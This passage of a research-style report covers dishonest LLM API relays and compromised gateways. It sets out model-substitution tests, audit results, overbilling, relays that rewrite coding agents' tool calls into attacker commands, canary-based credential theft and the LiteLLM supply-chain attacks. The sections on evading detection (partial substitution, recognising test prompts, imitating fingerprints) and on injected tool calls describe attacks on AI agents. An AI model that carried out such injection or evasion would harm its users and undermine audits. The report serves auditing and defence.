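2. The tester puts these questions to the official model once more and counts how often it contradicts its recorded answers. This gives *p*<sub>0</sub>, an upper limit on its true rate of disagreement, with 99% confidence.
3. The tester sends the same questions to the relay and counts *k* mismatches among *n* valid answers.

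The test flags the relay if

P(*X* ≥ *k*) < 0.05, where *X* ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*<sub>0</sub>).

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the test had 224 questions, and the official model gave conflicting answers to three of them (1.3%). That puts *p*<sub>0</sub> at about 4.4%, so a relay needs roughly 16 mismatches to be flagged. One relay had about 30 (13.4%).

In trials with 16 models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a model from the same or a lower price class. It produced no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model. Testing whether a relay delivers the genuine GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions have been prepared.

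#### Output distributions

Model Equality Testing (MET) collects many answers to the same prompts from the relay and the official API, and measures how much the two groups differ. It then shuffles the answers between the groups many times. If few shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the original, the two services probably don't draw their answers from the same distribution. The test doesn't need a list of suspected substitutes, but it can't identify a substitute model, and any change in the output can trigger it, whatever the cause.

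#### Fingerprints

A fingerprint test compares the relay's answers with profiles of many known models and picks the closest. LLMmap does this with a fixed set of revealing questions. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, instead ask for random digits or strings. Models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits. Their system, IRIS, estimates how likely each known model is to have produced a given string and combines the evidence from many requests. A fingerprint test can suggest which model answered, but only among those it has a profile for.

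### What audits of relays have found

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang and colleagues tested three services, labelled A, E and H, of the 17 shadow APIs they had identified. Between September and December 2025, they compared eight models at each service with the official versions.

The largest gaps were in medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each of the three services. On a test of legal reasoning, it scored 40–43 percentage points lower through the services. In competition mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower through service A. Service E averaged only 2.6 points below the official APIs in mathematics and science.

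Zhang and colleagues also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests, and scored the answers for harmfulness. One attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API but 0.67–0.68 through the three services. A researcher who used one of them would have underestimated how vulnerable Google's model was. Another attack, on GPT-5 mini, scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 through OpenAI, a tiny difference.

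LLMmap failed to match the advertised model in 11 of the 24 cases (45.8%), but this figure is uncertain evidence of substitution. In four of the 11, the closest match was a small open-weight model from another developer. For example, answers sold as GPT-5 at services A and E most resembled those of GLM-4-9B. Yet both services scored only 2–8 points below the official GPT-5 in competition mathematics, which would be hard to explain if such a small model had answered every request.

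In the other seven cases, the closest match was a model related to the advertised one. In two of these, it was a larger and more expensive model (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini). A relay has no obvious reason to substitute a more expensive model, so some of the mismatches are probably test errors.

Estimates of how often LLMmap wrongly flags a genuine model differ widely. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three honest and three substituted services they had set up themselves, and it wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time. Fang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, found that it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine models. If all 24 services were honest, the lower rate would produce about one false mismatch and the higher rate seven or eight. The 11 mismatches exceed both, but 45.8% is not a reliable estimate of the share of services that cheated.

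A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee good performance either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, even though its score on the medical questions dropped by about 47 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services used the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money.

Other audits have also found large differences between services. Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways with a suite they built, called GateScope. The suite consists of 55 questions, each sent five times, and a classifier predicts which model answered from features such as correctness, the number of reasoning steps and formatting. The classifier attributed 97% of the official GPT-5's answers to GPT-5. Among the nine gateways that offered this model, that share was above 90% for four and below 50% for three, with the lowest at 13%.

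GateScope also checks whether a gateway drops part of a long conversation without disclosing it. In one test, the user stated a preference, changed it later and asked about it at the end of 25 turns. GPT-4o passed the final check in all five runs on OpenAI's API but in only two of five at one gateway. The gateway may have shortened the conversation or used a weaker model.

Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 models across six relay platforms, and six of them were Claude models. They also found seven platforms that sold the same Claude models in a cheap and an expensive tier. KBF flagged Claude Opus 4.6 on five platforms in the cheap tier but on only one in the expensive tier. It flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two platforms in the cheap tier and one in the expensive tier.

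### Twenty relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

Wu and colleagues tested more recent models in October 2026. They chose 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged about the same or more. All had English-language websites and accepted cards or PayPal, so the sample leaves out relays that take only cryptocurrency or have no English-language website.

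They asked both official models and three cheaper ones (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-4.5-Flash) 96 questions, three times each. A question qualified if the official model answered correctly at least twice and at least two of the cheaper models each failed at least twice. They selected 25 questions for each official model, some about recent events and others that smaller or weaker models tend to get wrong.

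They then asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API, for up to 125 answers from each. They flagged a relay if its accuracy differed significantly from the official model's after correcting for multiple comparisons. They also flagged differences of at least 20 percentage points that were close to significant.

In the first round, they flagged seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the other ten for at least one model. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), so the link with price is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They also chose the relays by hand and enlarged the sample after a pilot with low-price relays. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy, but with only 24 data points they could easily have missed one.

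Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later with new official answers. The table shows some of the relays they flagged in at least one round. Each gap is the official model's accuracy minus the relay's.

| Relay and model | Official accuracy, first round | Relay accuracy, first round | Gap, first round | Gap, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R20, Opus (low price) | 100% | 40.9% | 59.1 points | 58.3 points |
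| R11, Opus (low price) | 99.2% | 41.8% | 57.4 points | 28.0 points |
| R17, Astra (low price) | 95.2% | 71.2% | 24.0 points | 3.2 points |
| R19, Astra (low price) | 99.2% | 93.6% | 5.6 points | 0.0 points |
| R10, Opus (official price) | 96.8% | 77.6% | 19.2 points | 20.0 points |
| R02, Astra (official price) | 96.8% | 99.2% | −2.4 points | 24.8 points |

R19 and R20 each count as one flagged relay, although R20's gap was about ten times as large.

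Of the 35 combinations of relay and model tested twice, nine had a flag in both rounds, five lost theirs, two gained one and 19 never had one. Three of the five lost flags came from gaps of less than nine points and may reflect chance. R02 is more troubling, because a customer who tested it in early October would have found nothing wrong. In the second round, some of its answers to a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature said the prize had not yet been awarded, while others were correct. R02 may have started sending some requests to an older model, which would explain the mixed answers.

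### How substitution escapes the tests

A relay can make substitution harder to detect by replacing only some of the answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this by mixing answers from the official models with answers from the cheaper ones. The table shows how often their test flagged the mixture in 1,000 simulations.

| Ordered model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | 100% replaced |
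|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

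If Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, answers a quarter of the requests, the test detects the substitution only 4.0% of the time. Luna has a later knowledge cutoff than Astra, so questions about recent events don't distinguish them. Wu and colleagues chose the questions partly because the cheaper models got them wrong, so even these detection rates are optimistic. The 11 relays not flagged in the first round could therefore still have been replacing some answers.

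More test requests help, but how many are needed depends on how different the two models are. Suppose a relay sends a share *ε* of requests to a substitute, and a fraction *q* of the substitute's answers are ones the genuine model would almost never give. As Zhang, Zhang and Qin show, the chance of seeing at least one such answer in *m* requests is

1 − (1 − *εq*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

If the substitute answers 10% of requests and half of its answers reveal the substitution, a tester needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of detecting it. If it answers only 5%, the tester needs 119, about twice as many. When the substitute is closely related to the ordered model, no single answer reveals the substitution, and the tester has to detect a slight shift in the average. The number of requests needed then grows with 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the share of requests the substitute answers, so halving that share quadruples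 the number needed.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin also simulated a relay that replaced 30% of its answers, using 17 models from OpenRouter. With 80 requests per test, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average and raised false alarms 1.7% of the time. That average covers 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models and leaves out the other 54, which were too hard to tell apart and included closely related models.

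In another form of conditional delivery, a relay that recognises a test can send the test requests to the genuine model. Fang and colleagues make tests harder to recognise by generating new questions that look like ordinary ones, but acknowledge that KBF can't protect against a relay that recognises them all. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) showed that a dishonest service can also train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. The experiments used only small models, and some checks still caught most imitations of a different model family.

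### Innocent explanations for a difference

A relay can fail an identity test even if it uses the right model. A common reason is a wrapper, meaning instructions or other material that the service adds around the customer's request. R10, for example, appears to add a coding client's instructions, which could explain its lower accuracy with Opus.

Fang and colleagues measured the effect of wrappers by testing five models in six setups. Most setups added a role, such as customer support or medical triage, and some also added retrieved documents or changed the temperature. The table shows how often each method wrongly flagged the genuine model and how often it detected a substitute.

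| Method | False alarms in 30 trials | Substitutions caught in 60 trials |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| MET | 29 | 60 |

The comparison favours KBF, which its developers designed to withstand such changes. MET tests for any difference in the output, including differences caused by a new role. Its 29 alarms are therefore false only if the customer wants to know which model answered.

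Refusals can also lower a relay's score. Wu and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer, and R14's only flag disappeared when they left refusals out. In the second round, R12 refused harmless questions in 29 of 135 Opus responses, compared with one refusal among the official responses. An extra content filter could cause this even if the model is unchanged.

A relay can also change a model's settings. If it lowers the amount of reasoning, the customer gets the right model but worse answers, as may have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This isn't model substitution, but a customer who paid for full reasoning would still object to it.

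Even honest hosts of the same open-weight model give measurably different answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin requested one such model from several hosts on OpenRouter, and IRIS could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs. The researchers attribute this to differences in the low-level software that does the calculations and to quantization, which means storing the model's parameters with less precision to save memory. A sensitive test can therefore flag a host even if it runs the model it advertises. Heavy quantization may still make the answers worse, so a customer might reasonably want to know about it.

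For these reasons, Wu and colleagues call their flags "behavioral inconsistency" and do not accuse any relay of substitution. The evidence of substitution is stronger when the answers also match a particular cheaper model and the relay's instructions, refusals and settings can't explain the difference.

### Tool calls despite a ban

Wu and colleagues tested whether relays respect a ban on tool calls by sending Opus requests that included a dummy tool called "noop" but forbade its use. Four relays returned calls to it anyway. There were 30 such calls in the first round, 24 of them from R11. A fifth relay, R08, returned two web-search calls from Astra even though the request offered no tools. The official APIs returned no tool calls in either round.

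The relay may have changed the request, the service behind it may have ignored the ban, or the relay may have introduced an error when it converted the response to another format. The calls stopped in the second round, and a separate screening for injected content confirmed none. Whatever the cause, an agent that relied on the ban and ran every tool call it received would have acted against its own instructions.

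### A bill for 4,418 tokens instead of 36

A relay can overcharge even when its prices are low, because it also reports how many tokens the customer used. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's API reported 36 input tokens. R01 and R20 reported 4,416 for the same request, and R11 reported 4,418. All three relays listed 4,224 of those tokens as cached.

R11 charged $1.50 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.15 per million cached ones. Its input charge for that question was therefore

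194 × $1.50/1,000,000 + 4,224 × $0.15/1,000,000 ≈ $0.00092.

At the same rate, 36 ordinary tokens would have cost $0.000054. The customer paid about 17 times as much for the input, although the reported token count was about 123 times as high. Added tokens increase the count proportionally more for short requests. If a relay added the same 4,382 tokens to an agent's request of 86,200 tokens (the average OpenRouter reported for October 2026), the count would rise by about 5%.

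Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the extra tokens came from a hidden prompt or from altered accounting, but they showed that R11's customers paid for them. The tokens R11 reported in the second round cost $1.20107 at its listed prices, and the account balance fell by $1.2011. Five other relays let customers check their balance, and the charges at those relays matched reported usage to the cent. Four more relays reported over 4,000 extra tokens for at least one model but offered no balance check, so it isn't clear whether their customers paid for them.

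Checking a bill against the relay's own token counts would not have revealed R11's surplus. Lin and colleagues checked GPT-4o charges this way at ten gateways. Eight charged exactly their published prices for the tokens they reported, while the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more. But one of the eight had reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI's API for the same questions. Its answers may have been longer, perhaps because they came from a different model, or the gateway may have inflated the count.

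## How often have tampering and theft been observed in practice?

Researchers have caught a small share of relays rewriting commands or using stolen keys, and have found intruders copying prompts at companies that host models. The evidence comes from three main studies published in 2026, which tested different services with different methods.

### Secret exfiltration and canary credentials

Secret exfiltration means copying passwords, keys or other private data from traffic without changing the traffic. Coding agents send a lot of this data. For example, if a developer asks an agent why a website won't start, the agent may open a configuration file that contains a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The key then passes through the routing platform in the next request and every later one.

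Comparing answers with those of the official API won't reveal such copying, so researchers plant canary credentials, decoy keys that exist only in their test traffic. An AWS canary is a working key to an empty account. The researchers never use it themselves, so anyone who logs in with it must have got it from someone who read the message, or read the message themselves.

Counts of theft based on canaries are minimums, because a canary reveals a theft only if the thief uses it. Someone who stores conversations to sell them may never try the keys, and a cautious thief may try only a few. If a thief tries one in every 1,000 stolen keys (an invented figure), a tester has a 1% chance of catching the theft with 10 canaries and a 95% chance with 3,000.

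### Injection and theft at 428 relays

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid relays from Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese second-hand marketplace) and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free relays from public communities. As Crosley describes, they registered an account on each relay, connected a coding agent in a sandbox and executed every tool call that came back. Their traffic also contained AWS canaries and the private key to a wallet of ether (ETH), a cryptocurrency, which anyone with the key could spend.

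They counted a relay as injecting code if it rewrote a tool call into a command, or a package installation, that an attacker controlled.

| Observed behaviour | Relays | Share of 428 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 9 | 2.1% |
| Injected code only when a trigger was met (included in the 9) | 2 | 0.5% |
| AWS canary used after passing through the relay | 17 | 4.0% |
| ETH taken from the planted wallet | 1 | 0.2% |

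Fu and colleagues add the last two rows and count 18 relays that abused credentials. Some of those may also have injected code, so between 18 and 27 relays, or roughly 4–6% of the sample, abused credentials, injected code, or did both.

One of the nine injecting relays was paid and eight were free. That is 3.6% of the 28 paid relays and 2.0% of the free ones. The difference is not reliable because, with only one paid case, the true share among similar paid relays could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18% (95% confidence interval). All 17 relays in the AWS row were free.

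Two of the nine acted only under certain conditions. One waited for 50 requests before acting. The other acted only in auto-approval sessions on projects written in Rust or Go. The operator may have chosen these languages because much cryptocurrency and cloud software uses them, but this is a guess.

Other relays may have had triggers that the tests never met, so the nine are also a minimum for this sample.

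It is harder to say who used the stolen keys. In a chain of relays, a login with a canary key shows that someone on the path read it, but not necessarily the operator of the relay under test. Liu and colleagues write that 17 relays were "touching" AWS canaries, which could mean anything from a single login to an attempt to take over the account.

The percentages also weight every relay equally. A free relay with a dozen users counts as much as a paid one with thousands, so 2.1% of relays could carry far more or far less than 2.1% of the traffic. The counts do not show how many developers were harmed, either. Fu and colleagues point out that the study counts relays and does not observe the agents that receive the altered responses.

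### A leaked key and a set of decoys

Liu and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out whether relays that seem harmless can expose their users.

In the first, they leaked an OpenAI key. Whoever picked it up generated 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4 and used the key in more than seven Codex sessions. That many tokens would be about 1,200 agent requests of the average size on OpenRouter in October 2026.

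Some of this use may have come from the people who found the key. But a relay operator can also add a leaked key to its pool of accounts and sell access to it. Customers' requests then go through a stranger's account, and an operator who buys keys in bulk may not know their source.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues set up the weakly protected decoy relays mentioned earlier. The decoys used 20 domains and 20 IP addresses, drew about 40,000 unauthorised access attempts and processed roughly 2.1 billion tokens, according to VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data*. The 440 Codex sessions that reached them came from 398 projects and exposed 99 credentials, which, unlike canaries, belonged to other people.

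Of the 440 sessions, 401 (91%) were in auto-approval mode. An attacker running the decoys could have sent commands to those agents without anyone confirming them. The figure supports Fu and colleagues' statement that most users run coding agents this way, but it covers only Codex users whose traffic had ended up on an unprotected relay, and they may be less cautious than most developers.

#### How an honest-looking path becomes exposed

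Security Arsenal describes a similar experiment by another researcher, who put a server online that accepted requests in OpenAI's format. It became part of other people's connections in stages:

1. Automated scanners searching the internet found the server.
2. Someone relabelled it with the names of sought-after models.
3. Directories that offer developers "free" access to models listed it.
4. A real coding agent sent it a session.

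The request contained the conversation history, a list of files, the paths of working folders and every tool the agent could run on the developer's machine. The researcher did not respond with any tool calls, but another operator could have.

A relay can use such a server as a cheap source of answers. The relay's operator may mean no harm and may only have chosen a supplier carelessly. The answers may look normal to the developer because the open server can forward requests to a genuine model.

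*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses at which AI software accepts connections). Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login check before visitors reach the software. The count covers AI endpoints in general, so it doesn't show how many belong to routing platforms or how many relays send traffic to them.

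### No confirmed injections in 3,332 responses

Wu and colleagues looked for injected content at the same 20 relays whose answers and bills they had checked. They sent requests for code and setup instructions, chosen to give a dishonest relay a chance to add something harmful. The requests fell into five classes: package names, hidden shell commands, suspicious web addresses, encoded content and installation instructions. They planned 50 requests for each combination of relay and model, with five wordings per class and two attempts at each wording. They sent the same requests to the official APIs.

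A program then screened the responses for package names that resembled well-known ones, unexpected web domains, potentially harmful commands and encoded text. The researchers read each suspicious response in context. They counted as injections only additions unrelated to the task, such as an irrelevant package or an unexplained download.

| Round | Relay responses | Flagged by the program | Confirmed injections |
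|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,686 | 48 | 0 |
| Second | 1,646 | 43 | 0 |
| Total | 3,332 | 91 | 0 |

The flagged responses contained legitimate packages, well-known example addresses or text that the program had misread. Three suggested installing scikit-learn, a common machine-learning package, to load a standard practice dataset. The reviewers initially disagreed about these three but decided that the suggestion was harmless, and a response from an official API included it too. In the first round, the program also flagged 16 responses from the official APIs, so a flag was weak evidence of tampering.

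#### The 0.09% upper limit

Finding no injections doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Suppose every response has the same independent chance *p* of containing an injection that the researchers would confirm. The chance of finding none in 3,332 responses is (1 − *p*)<sup>3332</sup>. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3332</sup> ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09%.

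If the true rate were above 0.09%, or about one response in 1,100, the chance of finding none would have been less than 5%.

Wu and colleagues warn that the responses may not be independent. An honest relay injects nothing however many requests it receives, so 50 clean responses from one relay are little evidence about another. Repeating the calculation with the 19 relays in the first-round screening instead of the 3,332 responses gives an upper limit of about 15%, so the result is compatible with as many as one in seven similar relays being malicious.

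The limit also depends on what share of real injections the screening program catches, which Wu and colleagues don't know. If it caught only half, the limit on actual injections would double to about 0.18%. They therefore describe 0.09% as a limit on confirmed injections, not on malicious content.

### Why nine relays and zero responses are compatible

Malicious behaviour at 2.1% of relays is compatible with a limit of 0.09%, because the 2.1% is a share of relays and the 0.09% is a share of responses. A relay that alters one response in 10,000 counts as malicious but hardly raises the share of altered responses.

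Sample size alone could explain the difference. If 2.1% of the relays available to Wu and colleagues were malicious, a random sample of 19 would include no malicious relays about 67% of the time. At 3.6%, the rate Liu and colleagues found among paid relays, it would include none about half the time.

The relays also came from different parts of the market. Wu and colleagues required an English website, payment by card or PayPal, public prices and a minimum deposit of no more than $15, while most of Liu and colleagues' sample was free. The operator of a free relay still has to pay for the models or use someone else's access, and may hope to earn money from the traffic. The operator of a paid relay could lose income if customers find malware, but one of the 28 paid relays still injected code.

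The test traffic differed even more. Liu and colleagues ran a coding agent, and the nine relays altered the tool calls it received. Wu and colleagues sent standalone requests, without secrets or long conversation histories, and looked for harmful content in the answers. They never ran a command or tool, so a relay that rewrites only tool calls would have had little to change.

Wu and colleagues might have set off one of the two triggers in Liu and colleagues' study, which waits for 50 requests, because they sent most relays well over 50 requests in total. They could hardly have set off the other, which requires an auto-approval session on a Rust or Go project, because they weren't running an agent.

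Wu and colleagues conclude that their result is consistent with attacks in other settings and that the two studies' rates should not be pooled. Together, the studies suggest that most relays don't inject code into every simple request, but that some do attack agents. The studies don't give a probability that applies to a particular relay.

### Stolen prompts at hosting providers

Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, looked for theft on a much larger scale. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports that the company planted canaries in two million prompts and found three provider breaches, prompt theft and zero-data-retention settings that were ignored. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, created Metasploit, a widely used tool for testing whether attackers can break into computer systems.

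The team sent the prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. The canaries, or fake secrets, included AWS keys, hostnames, web addresses and passwords (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). The team used each secret only once, in one prompt to one provider (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). Moore controlled the servers and accounts that would register any use of the secrets. A login therefore identified both the prompt and the provider, which makes a leak easier to trace than in a test of relays with unknown suppliers.

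Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers stole data from three hosting providers, starting in mid-July. None of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to add their own users to the accounts. The keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. On November 1, the same attackers began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for finding ways into computer systems.

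A couple of hundred keys is about 0.01% of two million prompts, but this percentage understates the danger because the attackers took everything Dragos sent to that provider while the theft was under way. Dragos considers it almost certain that they also copied the requests the provider was processing for real customers. A test that ended in September would have missed the October thefts.

Other leaks did not involve a break-in. Constantin reports that resellers and a Chinese AI lab also used canaries that often came from prompts marked for zero data retention. Cornelißen writes that intermediaries read prompts and that some prompts reached companies that should never have seen them. A host can therefore be another intermediary that passes prompts to companies neither the user nor the routing platform chose.

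Dragos's results concern theft, not altered answers. They also don't give a rate of compromised providers, which would require both the number tested and the number breached.

### OpenRouter's response

Dragos published its findings on November 19. Three days later, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers from its platform and withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, each one provider's entry point for a particular model. The researchers had flagged some of the providers concerned, and OpenRouter withdrew the status from other endpoints as a precaution. It said it had notified all customers who might be affected.

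According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter had not named the three removed providers as of December 1. They may not be the three that attackers broke into, because OpenRouter removed them based on its own investigations, which also covered violations of data policies. OpenRouter's announcement links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together but doesn't identify them as the removed providers. Together's notice concerns prompts that leaked in June and July 2026, so some may have leaked before Dragos began its tests.

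OpenRouter says the findings "did not show any breach or unauthorized access of OpenRouter". Moore's method supports this because it traced the leaks to particular providers, whereas a thief inside OpenRouter could have copied canaries sent to any of the providers behind it. But canaries can't rule out that someone copied data at OpenRouter without using it, so OpenRouter's statement about the findings doesn't prove that no breach has ever occurred.

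#### What zero data retention can do

The zero-data-retention setting only limits which hosts receive a request. OpenRouter still has to give the host the full prompt, and the host needs the prompt in readable form to run the model.

The setting therefore doesn't protect prompts if a host stores them despite its policy or forwards them to a company with a different one. It also fails if an intruder copies them during processing, before the host can delete them. Constantin quotes Moore as saying of this last problem that "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

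The setting still has some value. It excludes hosts that openly keep data, and if a host really deletes its prompts, an intruder who breaks in later can't read them.

Rašić calls the setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule". He argues that OpenRouter's system worked as designed and that there was no security breach, only providers that broke their promises. That description fits a host that keeps or resells prompts, but not the three break-ins that the hosts had failed to notice. He advises sending requests only to specific providers that the customer can vouch for. This would reduce the number of companies that see the data, but a customer who vets a host is unlikely to discover an intruder that the host has missed.

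OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continually. It is also checking network paths for hosts that forward requests to other companies, and it will require assurances and validation before it restores an endpoint's status. Continual testing is useful because a provider that is secure now may not stay secure, though a provider that recognises the test prompts could still evade detection.

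### What no study has sampled

The studies differ in what they could have detected.

| Behaviour | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Moore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered tool calls | Yes | Only calls that broke a ban or appeared without any tools on offer | No |
| Harmful code or links in a text answer | Not counted | Yes | No |
| Use of a stolen key | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copying without later use | No | No | No |

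None of these studies drew a random sample of routing platforms. No complete list exists to sample from, and relays open and close too quickly for one to stay accurate. Wu and colleagues also sent all their requests from the United States, so they could have missed a relay that treats customers in other countries differently.

Nobody has published an injection rate for large hosted aggregators, which carry a great deal of traffic. Dragos's findings concern the hosts behind an aggregator, and Wu and colleagues do not name the relays they studied. There is no comparable survey of self-hosted gateways. Outsiders can't register on a company's internal gateway, and a company that finds tampering there has little reason to disclose it unless the law requires it.

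The studies of injection also used the researchers' own test accounts, so they would miss an operator who attacks only a particular bank or software company. To measure such attacks, researchers would need to compare what providers sent with what real customers received, over many ordinary sessions. The researchers did not have both sets of records in any of these studies.

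## How do outsiders take over an honestly run gateway?

Anyone who breaks into an honestly run gateway gains its operator's powers. In 2026, some attackers planted malicious code in gateway software before organisations installed it, while others exploited flaws or default passwords in gateways that were already running. LiteLLM is the best-documented target of both kinds of attack.

### What a gateway holds

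Attackers target gateways mainly for the API keys they hold. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* points out that one LiteLLM server can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Gemini. The server may also have permissions in its operator's cloud account and connections to internal databases and code. Wiz is a cloud security company that sells protection against such attacks, but the risk follows from a gateway's job of connecting to these services.

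Criminals can use stolen keys straight away to run models on someone else's account and leave the owner with the bill, which is called LLMjacking. An intruder can also copy any passwords that pass through the gateway.

Gateways can leak keys even without an attack. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that some custom guardrails caused it to copy users' authorization headers, including API keys in plain text, into its spending logs, where anyone with access to the logs could take them.

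### The March 2026 compromise

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free program that scans software for security problems. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a release. On March 19, a hacking group called TeamPCP misused one of Trivy's service accounts to publish a malicious version, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also moved 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code, so even projects set to use an older version of the add-on received that code.

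LiteLLM's build system installed the security scanner Trivy without specifying a version. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the poisoned scanner copied LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token, which lets its holder upload new versions of the package. Snyk and BoostSecurity disagree about which build service leaked the token, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the exposure came through Trivy.

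On March 24, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they bypassed the normal release process and uploaded the files directly to PyPI, so the source code on GitHub was unaffected.

In version 1.82.7, the malware was hidden in the gateway's main file and ran when a program loaded the gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware also ran in Python programs that never used LiteLLM.

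OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the official advisory, lists what the malware collected:

- keys for logging in to other servers
- credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories and databases
- configuration files and environment variables, where developers often keep API keys
- command histories and cryptocurrency wallet keys

The malware sent all this to models.litellm.cloud, a domain that doesn't belong to LiteLLM and had been registered the day before. It also installed a background program called "System Telemetry Service", which checked every five minutes for new code to download and run. Neither LiteLLM nor OSV describes any change to model responses, but the attackers could have used this program to add one later.

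#### Discovery and removal

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch found the malware because a mistake in it made his computer run out of memory. He was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor that installed LiteLLM as one of its components. The startup file launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another, and so on. McMahon used Claude to examine a fresh download in an isolated container. Claude confirmed the malicious code and suggested whom to contact at PyPI, as Willison recounts.

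When users discussed the problem on LiteLLM's GitHub page, the attackers tried to suppress the discussion. They used 73 hijacked accounts to post 88 comments in 102 seconds, then closed the discussion from a LiteLLM maintainer's account. Users then opened a new one.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, while Snyk says about three hours. Snyk's figure seems more likely, because McMahon's public report came 69 minutes after the first upload, and LiteLLM's figure would mean PyPI acted half an hour before that report. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems.

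Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, were not affected because the image specifies exact versions of its components.

#### Why this was not dependency confusion

In dependency confusion, an attacker learns the name of a company's private package and publishes a malicious package with the same name on a public registry. The company's build system then downloads the public one by mistake. Some accounts use this term for the March attack, which used a different technique.

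This was a supply-chain attack using stolen publishing credentials, not dependency confusion, in which a build system confuses two packages. The attackers used LiteLLM's real token to publish under LiteLLM's real name, so users received exactly the package they asked for. The usual protection against dependency confusion, which is to reserve private names or block public copies of them, would not have helped. Checking the download's hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, would not have helped either. Snyk explains that the hash matched because PyPI itself was listing the malicious file.

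### The October 2026 compromise

In October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published malware. LiteLLM had tightened its security after March, but the attackers got in another way, which Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace step by step:

1. On May 27, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running coding agents. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key.
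2. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave full control of all the company's code repositories.
3. The attacker used LiteLLM's build system to extract more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. The approval rules blocked this, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token.
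5. On October 21, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway, because the owner's token allowed it.

| | March | October |
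|---|---|---|
| Way in | A poisoned scanner stole the publishing token | An exposed key led to the owner's GitHub token |
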